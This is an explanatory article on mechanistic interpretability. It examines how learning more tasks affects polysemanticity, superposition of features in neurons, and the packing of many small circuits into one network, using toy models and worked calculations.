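# How the number of tasks a network learns changes how hard it is to interpret

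## What counts as a task and what makes a network hard to interpret

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and training automatically sets the numbers used in those steps. Nobody writes down the method the network learns, so researchers have to recover it by examining the network's internal computations.

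How much of a network's computation researchers can recover depends heavily on the network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained only to add two whole numbers modulo 113 (totals wrap round at 113, as hours do on a clock). They worked out its complete algorithm, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A formula based on this algorithm reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Researchers have recovered far less from language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that even the successful cases capture only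 a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The adding network is a narrow model with one task, while the language model is a general one with more tasks than anyone has counted. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two results comes from this. Learning more tasks could make a network harder or easier to interpret. The network may need more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons and become harder to tell apart. But a network that has to carry out many tasks also has fewer ways of doing all of them well, so its internal structure may become more regular. Testing either prediction requires fixed definitions of "task" and "hard to interpret", which researchers use loosely.

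### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. Neurons are grouped in layers, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

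A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work assumes that each feature has its own direction in the activation space and that a layer's activations are roughly a sum of such directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, w₁ is the first feature's direction, and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. This is a working assumption with known exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction captures.

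The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Bereska and Gavves treat features as units that do not break down into simpler independent parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activity both predict the presence of some concept and affect what the model does about it. Researchers using these two definitions could count different numbers of features in the same layer.

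A circuit is a set of neurons, features or larger components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour of a network. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a dictionary much larger than the layer's width. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and active entries, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Researchers then label an entry by reading the inputs that activate it most. These labels deserve some caution, because Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

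### Three meanings of "more tasks"

From here on, "task" means an input-output rule that a network learns in training. A network can have many tasks in at least three ways.

A network may compute several outputs from the same input. For example, it might receive two numbers and output their sum, which one is larger, and whether both are even. All three rules apply to every input, so the network has to hold the information for all of them at the same time.

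Alternatively, the context may select one of several rules. The network receives the same two numbers plus a cue that means "add" or "subtract". Only one rule applies at a time, so features that serve only the other rule can stay inactive. But the network has to use the cue to prevent the wrong rule from affecting the answer.

Tasks are hardest to count in next-word prediction. Formally, a language model has one task, predicting the next piece of text, but doing this well takes arithmetic for some sentences and geography or rhyme for others. The training text doesn't mark where one skill ends and the next begins, so any count of tasks depends on how a researcher divides them. For language models, "more tasks" means a broader mixture of text.

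The lines researchers draw between tasks can differ greatly from the model's own divisions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that a task in circuit research is a human-defined concept represented by a set of example prompts. Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, included addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, where the model has to recall which object a prompt placed in which box. For each task they extracted a circuit and measured its faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit is switched off. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with no circuit. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently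 handles the two tasks differently. Yet when Rai and colleagues mixed the two sets of prompts half and half, the standard method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and the scores did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

The opposite error, where one label covers several mechanisms, is harder to establish. Rai and colleagues also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, where the variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that the mechanisms are separate or that one contains the other. In the remaining 7 pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant. Only those 7 are strong evidence of different mechanisms under one name, and none of them came from addition or from completing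 repeated sequences. So some human categories do match what the model does, but we can't tell which ones from the category alone.

### Polysemanticity without crowding

The first prediction, that tasks crowd features together, is usually based on observations of single neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. Such neurons are common in language models, so the simplest way to explain a network, labeling each neuron and then reading off the connections, doesn't work.

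Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up some of any active feature that overlaps with it. People often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but even a layer of two neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

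Suppose the layer represents two features, f₁ and f₂, and each has a neuron to itself. The first neuron's activation is f₁ and the second's is f₂. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The activations become

neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two features still lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so both can be recovered exactly. Adding the activations and dividing by √2 gives f₁, and subtracting the first activation from the second and dividing by √2 gives f₂. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the directions of features, not the responses of neurons.

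Real crowding occurs when, for example, one neuron stores two features that are each either on or off. The first feature pushes the activation up and the second pushes it down, so a positive activation means the first is on and a negative one means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the activation is the same as when both are off. Shi and colleagues show that if each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing "off" for the other gives an expected error of p. When p is 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Crowding therefore reduces error when features are rare, which matters for what happens as a network learns more tasks.

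Whether a harmless rotation is likely depends on the layer. Where a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason for features to line up with the neuron axes. The layers of a transformer, the standard language-model design, also read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. No operation in the residual stream favours one set of axes over another, so we should expect polysemantic axes there with or without crowding. Bereska and Gavves mention another cause, noise during training, which can spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared although the features did not outnumber the neurons. Success with a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that crowding is the cause, since the method can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. If polysemantic neurons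 become more common as a network learns more tasks, crowding is one of several possible explanations.

### Five measures of difficulty

Studies of the effect of tasks on interpretability measure quite different things under similar names. Five measures recur.

- Features per neuron. Shi and colleagues define this as the number of features that a single decoder can read back to a stated accuracy, divided by the layer's width. A value above one means crowding. The choice of decoder matters: in the one-neuron example above, when the features are rare, the value is two for a decoder that includes a ReLU and zero for a purely linear one held to a reasonably strict accuracy.

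- Separability of tasks under ablation. To ablate a part of a network is to replace its activations with neutral reference values. If ablating the parts used for one task leaves the other tasks intact, the tasks are separable; if it damages them as well, they are entangled. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score called specificity, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

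- Number of rival explanations that fit. Several different circuits or algorithms may pass the same tests on the same network. The more of them there are, the less it means to have found one.

- Similarity between separately trained networks. If training repeatedly leads to the same structure, an explanation of one network carries over to others. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a weak version, in which networks settle on analogous solutions that differ in detail, from a strong version, in which the same features and circuits recur. They find evidence for the weak version only.

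- Share of behaviour explained. This can be the variation in outputs that a formula reproduces, the faithfulness of a circuit, or the proportion of prompts for which researchers feel they have an account. The 95% for the adding network and the quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku are both figures of this kind, but they are not on one scale. The first compares a formula with a network's outputs. The second is the researchers' own judgement, prompt by prompt.

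These measures can disagree about the same network. The rotated layer has one feature per neuron, so it counts as uncrowded. But if its first neuron is set to zero, reading either feature returns (f₁ + f₂)/2, an equal blend of the two. Researchers would therefore find the features entangled if they ablated individual neurons, but perfectly separable if they removed the direction belonging to f₁.

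Similarity has the same problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 analysis of how a two-layer network learns the adding task, finds that the random starting weights determine the network's frequencies, meaning how fast the angle turns as the number grows. Two such networks can therefore use the same algorithm but have different features. The mixed circuit of Rai and colleagues shows that an explanation can account for a high share of behaviour and still be wrong about how many mechanisms there are.

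Part of the reason is that the measures support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. At the lowest, the activations contain some trace of a feature. At the second, a decoder of a stated kind can read the feature's value accurately; at the third, researchers have identified its actual direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route; at the sixth, the explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence at one level does not automatically establish another. A count of features per neuron concerns the second level and an ablation result the fifth, so a study could find, without contradiction, that extra tasks worsen the result on one measure and leave the other unchanged.

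### What else changes with the number of tasks

Adding a task to a network always changes something else too. The most obvious example is the number of features, because a new task usually depends on properties of the input that the old ones ignored. If the network becomes more crowded, the cause may be those extra features, regardless of how many tasks they belong to. The number of features does not always rise with the number of tasks. One complicated task may need hundreds of features, and a second task that depends on the same underlying quantities may add none.

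Adding tasks also tends to change sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active, but the effect depends on how the tasks are added. When context selects which rule applies, each added rule takes a share of the inputs, so features specific to the older rules are active less often and can share neurons with less interference. Adding outputs computed from the same input doesn't have this effect, because every rule always applies. Two experiments could therefore add the same number of tasks to networks of the same width and get different amounts of superposition.

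More tasks also generally bring more varied data, which can rule out shortcuts that work only on a narrower set of inputs. Varied data might do this even if the number of tasks stayed fixed. If the total amount of training stays the same, adding tasks also means the network trains less on each one, and its computation for a task may be harder to interpret just because it has only partly learned that task.

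General models are also large because their tasks demand it, and a larger model has more room for separate features but more parts to examine. The adding network has a single layer with 512 hidden neurons. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues needed a dictionary of 30 million features, which still reproduced the model imperfectly. The adding network also has only 12,769 possible inputs (113 × 113), so Nanda and colleagues could compare their formula with the network on every one. No one can test a language model on every possible input, and that would still be true of a model of the same size that had learned only one open-ended task, such as translating from French.

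## How more tasks crowd features into the same neurons, in theory

Most of the theory of crowding comes from toy models, which are small, artificial networks whose features researchers choose. Researchers can then check which features a network keeps, which it drops and which share a direction. Nobody can do this for a language model, because nobody has a full list of its features. The toy models below let researchers set the number of features and how rarely each one is active. They have no setting for the number of tasks, but adding tasks changes the other two.

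### A network that only stores its input

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to pass a list of n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the list. Each number stands for one feature. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
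2. Compress it to h = Wx. The weights W form a table with m rows and n columns, and column wᵢ is the direction of feature i.
3. Rebuild the input as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction, and b shifts each of these readings up or down by a constant.
4. Compute the loss, the sum over all features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², and adjust W and b to reduce it. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on it costs.

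Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, in which wᵢ · wⱼ is zero for directions at right angles.

Without the ReLU, overlap never helps. The best such network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however rare the features are. The ReLU can make overlap useful because it removes negative interference. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so wᵢ · wⱼ = −½ for every pair. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU turns them into t, 0 and 0. The network can therefore store three features in two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. As with two features on one neuron, errors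 appear when features are active together. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero.

Networks learn this trade-off through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it stored only two, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

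The layer h has no ReLU of its own, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of a residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was active on at least about half the inputs, but every neuron was polysemantic when each feature was active on 8% or fewer. The numbers of features and neurons stayed the same, so the neurons became hard to interpret only because the features were rarer.

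### How a layer divides up its dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. The feature's capacity is 1 if it is at right angles to all the others, ½ if it shares a dimension with one feature of equal length that points the opposite way, and 0 if the network doesn't represent it. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

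The best way to divide this budget depends on each feature's marginal gain, which is how much a little more capacity for that feature would reduce the loss. If one feature had a larger marginal gain than another, moving capacity to it would reduce the loss, so at the optimum all features that share dimensions have the same marginal gain. Some features are so important that their gain is still above this level when they have a full dimension, so they keep the whole dimension. Others have a gain below this level even with no capacity, so the network doesn't represent them.

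Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that squares its activations, and found that features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is active with probability p, and takes values spread evenly around zero when active, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so it can share dimensions only if p is below 0.6.

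Their solution also shows how important a feature must be to be guaranteed its own dimension as the number of features grows. Suppose a layer has D dimensions and N features, all equally important except one. That feature is guaranteed its own dimension once it is (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others. With 1,000 dimensions, it has to be about twice as important if there are 2,000 features and about five times as important if there are 5,000. A feature can therefore lose its own dimension just because the network has learned other features.

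### From features to tasks

Suppose a network learns T tasks, each using ten features of its own, and context selects one task for each input. The network has 10T features to store and, if the tasks are equally common, each feature is active 1/T as often as it would be with a single task. Having more features and using each one less often both favour superposition, while the number of features active on any one input stays the same.

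Rarity also protects features from being dropped. In Scherlis and colleagues' formula, if the ten features are active whenever their task is selected, the kurtosis is 1.8T. With 1,000 dimensions, the network drops an exceptional feature only if it is less than about a ninetieth as important as the others, and this threshold is nearly the same for 200 tasks as for 500. The extra rarity makes up for the extra features. (The formula assumes that features are active independently of each other, which is not true within a task.)

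If every task applies to every input, 10T features are active at once and none is rare. The toy model represents as many of these features as it has dimensions and drops the rest, instead of packing them together. A network that has to do all the tasks well therefore needs a wider layer.

In an experiment that resembles a network learning two tasks, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set switched on and off together. The network represented the features within each set in directions nearly at right angles, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. In a smaller experiment, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If tasks behave like these sets, the features that share a neuron will tend to come from unrelated tasks, which makes the neuron especially hard to label.

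A crowded network can look uncrowded to someone who studies it on one task at a time. Elhage and colleagues suggest that simple methods might work well on such a narrow range of inputs, but that this would not be enough to support claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for every input the model might receive.

Unlike in a real multitask network, both sets in the experiment could be active on the same input, and the network had no separate signal for which set was active. A network with a reliable task cue could use the same ten dimensions for both tasks without interference, by reading them differently depending on the cue. The toy model may therefore underestimate how much tasks can share dimensions.

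### Ten tasks and 500 tasks in the same layer

Neurons can become unreadable while the network keeps working. Suppose, for example, that a layer has 1,000 neurons and each task adds ten features. Each feature is spread over ten neurons chosen at random, with random signs. T tasks then create 10T features and 100T links between features and neurons, so the average neuron takes part in T/10 features.

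| Tasks | Features | Features per dimension | Features each neuron takes part in | Features active on one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

With ten tasks, the network has far more room than the features need, but about a quarter of the neurons already take part in two or more features because features are assigned to neurons at random. With 100 tasks, the features could still all be at right angles to each other, but the average neuron takes part in ten of them. With 500 tasks, the average neuron takes part in 50 features from about 48 different tasks, so seeing it fire would tell someone very little about the input.

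To see whether the network can still read its own features, consider two random directions of length one in a space of d dimensions. Their overlap averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k other features are active at strength 1, the overlaps add up to an error with a standard deviation of about

√(k/d) = √(10/1,000) = 0.1

The signal has strength 1, so an absent feature would need an error of five standard deviations to look half as strong as a present one. The formula does not include the number of tasks, so the error is the same for ten tasks as for 500, provided only one is active at a time. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses a more exact version that allows for directions spaced as well as possible. For 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this spacing lowers the error only to about 0.09, so random directions are nearly as good as the best ones.

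If all 500 tasks were active at once, k would be 5,000 and the error would be about 2.2, more than twice the signal. Even 50 simultaneous tasks would give an error of 0.7.

The example assumes that the tasks have no features in common, that every feature is equally strong, and that the layer doesn't get wider as tasks are added. It also assumes that activations can be negative, which lets errors of opposite sign cancel. Neurons with a ReLU can't do this, so the constant b would have to correct for the resulting bias. The figure of 50 features per neuron depends on how many neurons each feature uses. If each feature used one neuron instead of ten, the average neuron would have five features, but the number of features per dimension would be the same.

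That spread depends partly on the design of the network. Scherlis and colleagues found that the ReLU toy model tends to arrange features in many small groups, such as opposite pairs, with each group at right angles to the others. One can choose axes for such a layer so that each neuron mixes only a few features. Their own network, which squares its activations, puts all the features that share dimensions in one large group, so each neuron mixes many features whichever axes one picks.

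### Features that share a neuron by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, show how polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues but has at least as many neurons as features, receives one feature at a time, and is trained with a penalty on the total size of its activations.

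The weights are random before training, so each feature is by chance connected most strongly to one neuron. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens them all at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until each feature is connected to only one neuron, usually the one with the strongest connection at the start. If two features started with their strongest connection to the same neuron, both may end up there.

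With m neurons, the chance that two given features start with the same leading neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/2m

For 1,000 neurons, this gives about 5 collisions with 100 features and about 20 with 200. In the example above, going from ten tasks to twenty quadruples the collisions, even though the layer still has five times as many neurons as features.

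Only about half of the collisions last. If the two weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU can separate the features and both stay. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and at least one loses the neuron. This predicts roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the narrowest width and 4 at the widest, and the counts followed it closely. A later workshop paper on the same model, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

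Both accounts predict that polysemantic neurons become more common as a network learns more tasks at a fixed width. Varying the width would help distinguish them, because 200 features need only 200 dimensions to avoid crowding, but about 20,000 neurons to bring the expected number of accidental collisions down to one. Training the same network from several random starts would also help, because accidental pairings should change from run to run, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that which features share depends strongly on which ones occur together.

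The weakest point of the accidental account is its assumption that two features are never active at once, so sharing a neuron causes no interference. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features are rarely active together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. The objection applies less to a network with many tasks. If 100 features are divided evenly over ten tasks, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs come from different tasks, and those pairs are never active together if context selects one task at a time. We might then expect accidental sharing to persist between features from different tasks but become less common among features of the same task.

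Lecomte and colleagues also concede that few modern networks use the penalty that drives their result. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) treat the accidental explanation as a complement to the crowding explanation, since it shows that polysemanticity can be stable without being necessary for good performance. It is still unknown how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

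### How wide a layer has to be

In 2026, Guo and colleagues measured when a layer stops dropping features. They trained the model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,000 features, all equally important. In narrow layers, the network stored one group of features and dropped the rest, even when all the features were equally common. As the layer widened, the stored group grew until it included every feature.

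The change happens because dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, while storing it causes interference that shrinks as the layer widens. If E features are active on an average input, the width at which storing everything becomes worthwhile grows like

E log(n/E)

The critical width depends on the total number of features, n, only through the logarithm. Absent features outnumber present ones by about n/E to one, so as n grows, the cutoff must be slightly stricter to avoid false readings. When context selects one task at a time, E stays at ten, and increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 500 raises the critical width by a factor of only about 1.6. When all the tasks apply at once and each task's features are individually rare, E and n grow together, and the critical width grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

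In these experiments the stored features always outnumbered the dimensions, and the ratio of features to dimensions was highest near the critical width. Widening a narrow layer can therefore make it more crowded at first, because the network uses the new room to store features it previously dropped. When features differed in how common they were, the network stored the rarest ones last and gave the common ones more room. By the same logic, a model trained on an uneven mixture of tasks should store the features of its common tasks more cleanly and drop those of its rare tasks first.

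These results concern average error. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study a stricter requirement, that ReLU(WᵀWx + b) identify exactly which features are on when each is either on or off. If each feature is on independently at random, they prove that suitable directions work for up to about d/log n active features in d dimensions, ignoring constant factors. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination of features allows far fewer active features, only about √d for directions with equal overlaps, or about 32 for 1,000 neurons.

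The difference matters because a task switches on the same features each time, not a random set. If their directions overlap badly, the task fails every time. Training can prevent this by putting those features at right angles, as it did in the experiment with two sets of ten. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also remark, citing earlier work, that training one network on several unrelated tasks makes it more polysemantic, but their theorems don't cover this.

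### What models of storage leave out

Most of these results assume that features are independent or nearly so, but real features are often correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Interference can be useful in this network. For example, if the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of one word raises the network's output for the other, which is often in the passage too.

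Under tight compression, the network grouped words by meaning, with clusters for sports, names and verbs. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they reappeared at 800 when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in language models. So crowding doesn't always mix unrelated features. If several tasks draw on related features, the overlaps between those features may reflect real relationships in the data, and a method designed to find separate, independent directions could give misleading results.

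Researchers also choose the toy models' features in advance and train the networks to reproduce all of them. A real network has to learn which properties of its input to represent, and it can discard any that its tasks don't require. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

They also mostly describe how networks store features. The network in the worked example stores 5,000 features in 1,000 neurons but computes nothing from them. A real layer has to combine features into new ones, and for some families of tasks this provably takes more neurons than storing the new features does.

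## How one network can run many small circuits, in theory

A layer might combine two stored features to compute a new one, such as whether a text is both in French and a question. A layer can compute more new features than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition, but errors can grow from layer to layer.

### Computing every AND with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which a layer receives m features, each on or off, with only a few on at a time. The layer has to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

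Their alternative shares neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and add a constant of −1. The neuron then stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are on.
2. To read the AND of two features, average all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons connect to both A and B. If only A and B are on, all 100 have an activation of 1, so their average is 1. If only A and C are on, the average should be 0, but about ten of them also connect to C and become active, so the average is about 0.1. If D is on as well, the error rises to about 0.2. The method therefore works only while few features are on at once.

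The width needed depends on how the inputs are represented. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width equal to a power of log m is enough if each input feature has its own neuron. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows like √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives a weaker bound of m^(2/3), which is also the rate in their theorem for networks with many layers. Those networks alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which push each feature back towards 0 or 1. The correction works only for up to about D^1.5 features in D neurons.

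These results describe growth rates, so they can't be used to estimate the size of a real network. Shi and colleagues calculate that with a million features, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion in the first result.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights very probably makes every pairwise AND readable. So researchers may be able to read "French and a question" from a layer's activations even if the network never uses that combination.

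### How many tasks fit in a given width

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit by counting. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs, depending on how someone sets its weights. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many possible lists that specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with D inputs and D outputs has D² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, then, up to a constant factor,

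D ≥ √(m′ log m′)

D neurons can compute at most about D²/log D new features. This limit applies even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, provided the share is below half. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes m′ features with about √m′ log m′ neurons, so the limit is nearly tight. By comparison, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

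If each task computes ten new features of its own, a network with D neurons can fit at most about D²/(10 log D) tasks. For 1,000 neurons, ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 10,000 tasks, compared with 100 if every feature had its own neuron. Doubling D nearly quadruples the limit.

The limit applies when the tasks could be anything. Computing all pairwise ANDs is one fixed task, which takes no bits to specify, so the construction of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons without contradicting the limit. Tasks that share a structure could also fit into a smaller network. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results cover only on-off features, and that the resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number of features active at once.

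Their construction also depends on how many outputs use each feature. For features that few outputs use, it gives each output a random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to those neurons. For features that many outputs use, it instead gives each input a reusable set of neurons. Two networks with the same number of tasks could therefore need different wiring, depending on how many features the tasks share.

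### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks, or circuits. They described how one large network could run many unrelated circuits if only a few are active on any input. They concluded that the number of circuits that fit grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

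A notice added to the post in August 2025 says that some of the mathematics was wrong. The error estimate was right for one layer, but with the original way of embedding circuits, errors grow too quickly over several layers. A corrected construction keeps the main conclusion but assigns neurons differently. Suppose each circuit has d neurons per layer, the large network has D, and at most z circuits are active at once. The assignment works as follows:

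1. Divide the D neurons into d equal groups. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so neurons of the same circuit never share.
2. Copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons in its group, chosen so that any two circuits have at most one neuron in common per group.
3. Add up the weights of all the circuits' copies to get the weights of the large network. To read a circuit neuron's value, average its S copies.
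4. Shuffle the assignment at every layer, so that circuits that share neurons in one layer mostly don't in the next.

Each circuit must also output zero when it is inactive, even if small disturbances reach it, and must not amplify such disturbances when it is active.

Researchers later built such a network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each. If each circuit had its own four neurons, only 250 would fit. The network used six copies of each circuit neuron, so each circuit took up 24 neurons in a layer, and the average neuron was part of about 13 circuits. Each circuit shared neurons with about 74 others.

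### How errors build up over layers

Suppose only circuit A in this network is active, and B is one of the 74 circuits that share neurons with it. One of the six copies of each of B's neurons also belongs to A, so B's readout is about a sixth of A's value when it should be zero. The typical leak across all the inactive circuits, as a fraction of the signal, is √(zd/D), or about 0.06 here.

The leak causes more trouble in the next layer. B is inactive, but its weights are still part of the large network, so they act on the leaked value and pass the result to B's neurons. Most of these neurons belong to no active circuit, so they stay at zero and block the leak. But if B also shares neurons with A in this layer, those neurons are already on because A is active, and the leak passes through them into A.

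About ten of the 556 inactive circuits share neurons with A in both layers. Each returns an error of about 1/36, since the signal shrinks to a sixth on the way out and again on the way back. Ten errors of this size with random signs add up to about √10/36, or 0.09. The general formula for the typical error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer on, is

√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

Errors in active circuits add up over layers because nothing removes them, while the leak into inactive circuits stays about the same size. Without the blocking, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor is about 1.5 here, and it is above 1 whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the network has.

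For average errors to stay small, zTd²/D² has to be small. For every circuit to work on every input, the number of circuits can be at most about

D²/(z²d²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. This estimate also requires z to be far below D/d, the number of circuits that would fit with separate neurons. Like storage in superposition, packing therefore helps only when few tasks apply to each input.

### A test with rotations

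In the hand-built network, each circuit received a point on a plane, given as two numbers, and rotated it by a fixed angle at every layer. Two of each circuit's four neurons held the point, and the other two held an on-off signal. The researchers first tried rotations without this signal, but these pass on even the smallest disturbance, which violates the condition for inactive circuits.

The signal points had length 1, so an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. With one active circuit, the average circuit had an error below 1 for four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits had errors below 1 for the first two. With two active circuits, all 557 had errors below 1 only for the first rotation. With three, at least one circuit had an error of 1 or more even for the first rotation.

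The error formula was accurate while errors were small, but errors later grew faster than it predicted. Once a leak is large enough to switch on an inactive circuit's on-off signal, more neurons become active and let more errors through, which the researchers called a seizure.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula for the maximum gives 62,500 circuits for these widths, but the network performed poorly with 557. The construction worked well only while T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. At this width, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. If the same threshold holds for wider networks, 10,000 neurons could run 25,000 circuits of this size, ten times as many as if each had its own neurons. Better error correction might help, but the researchers expected it to be very difficult to fit many more circuits into the original network. They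 suspect that language models may not have many more independent circuits than neurons, because facts with the same answer can share one lookup.

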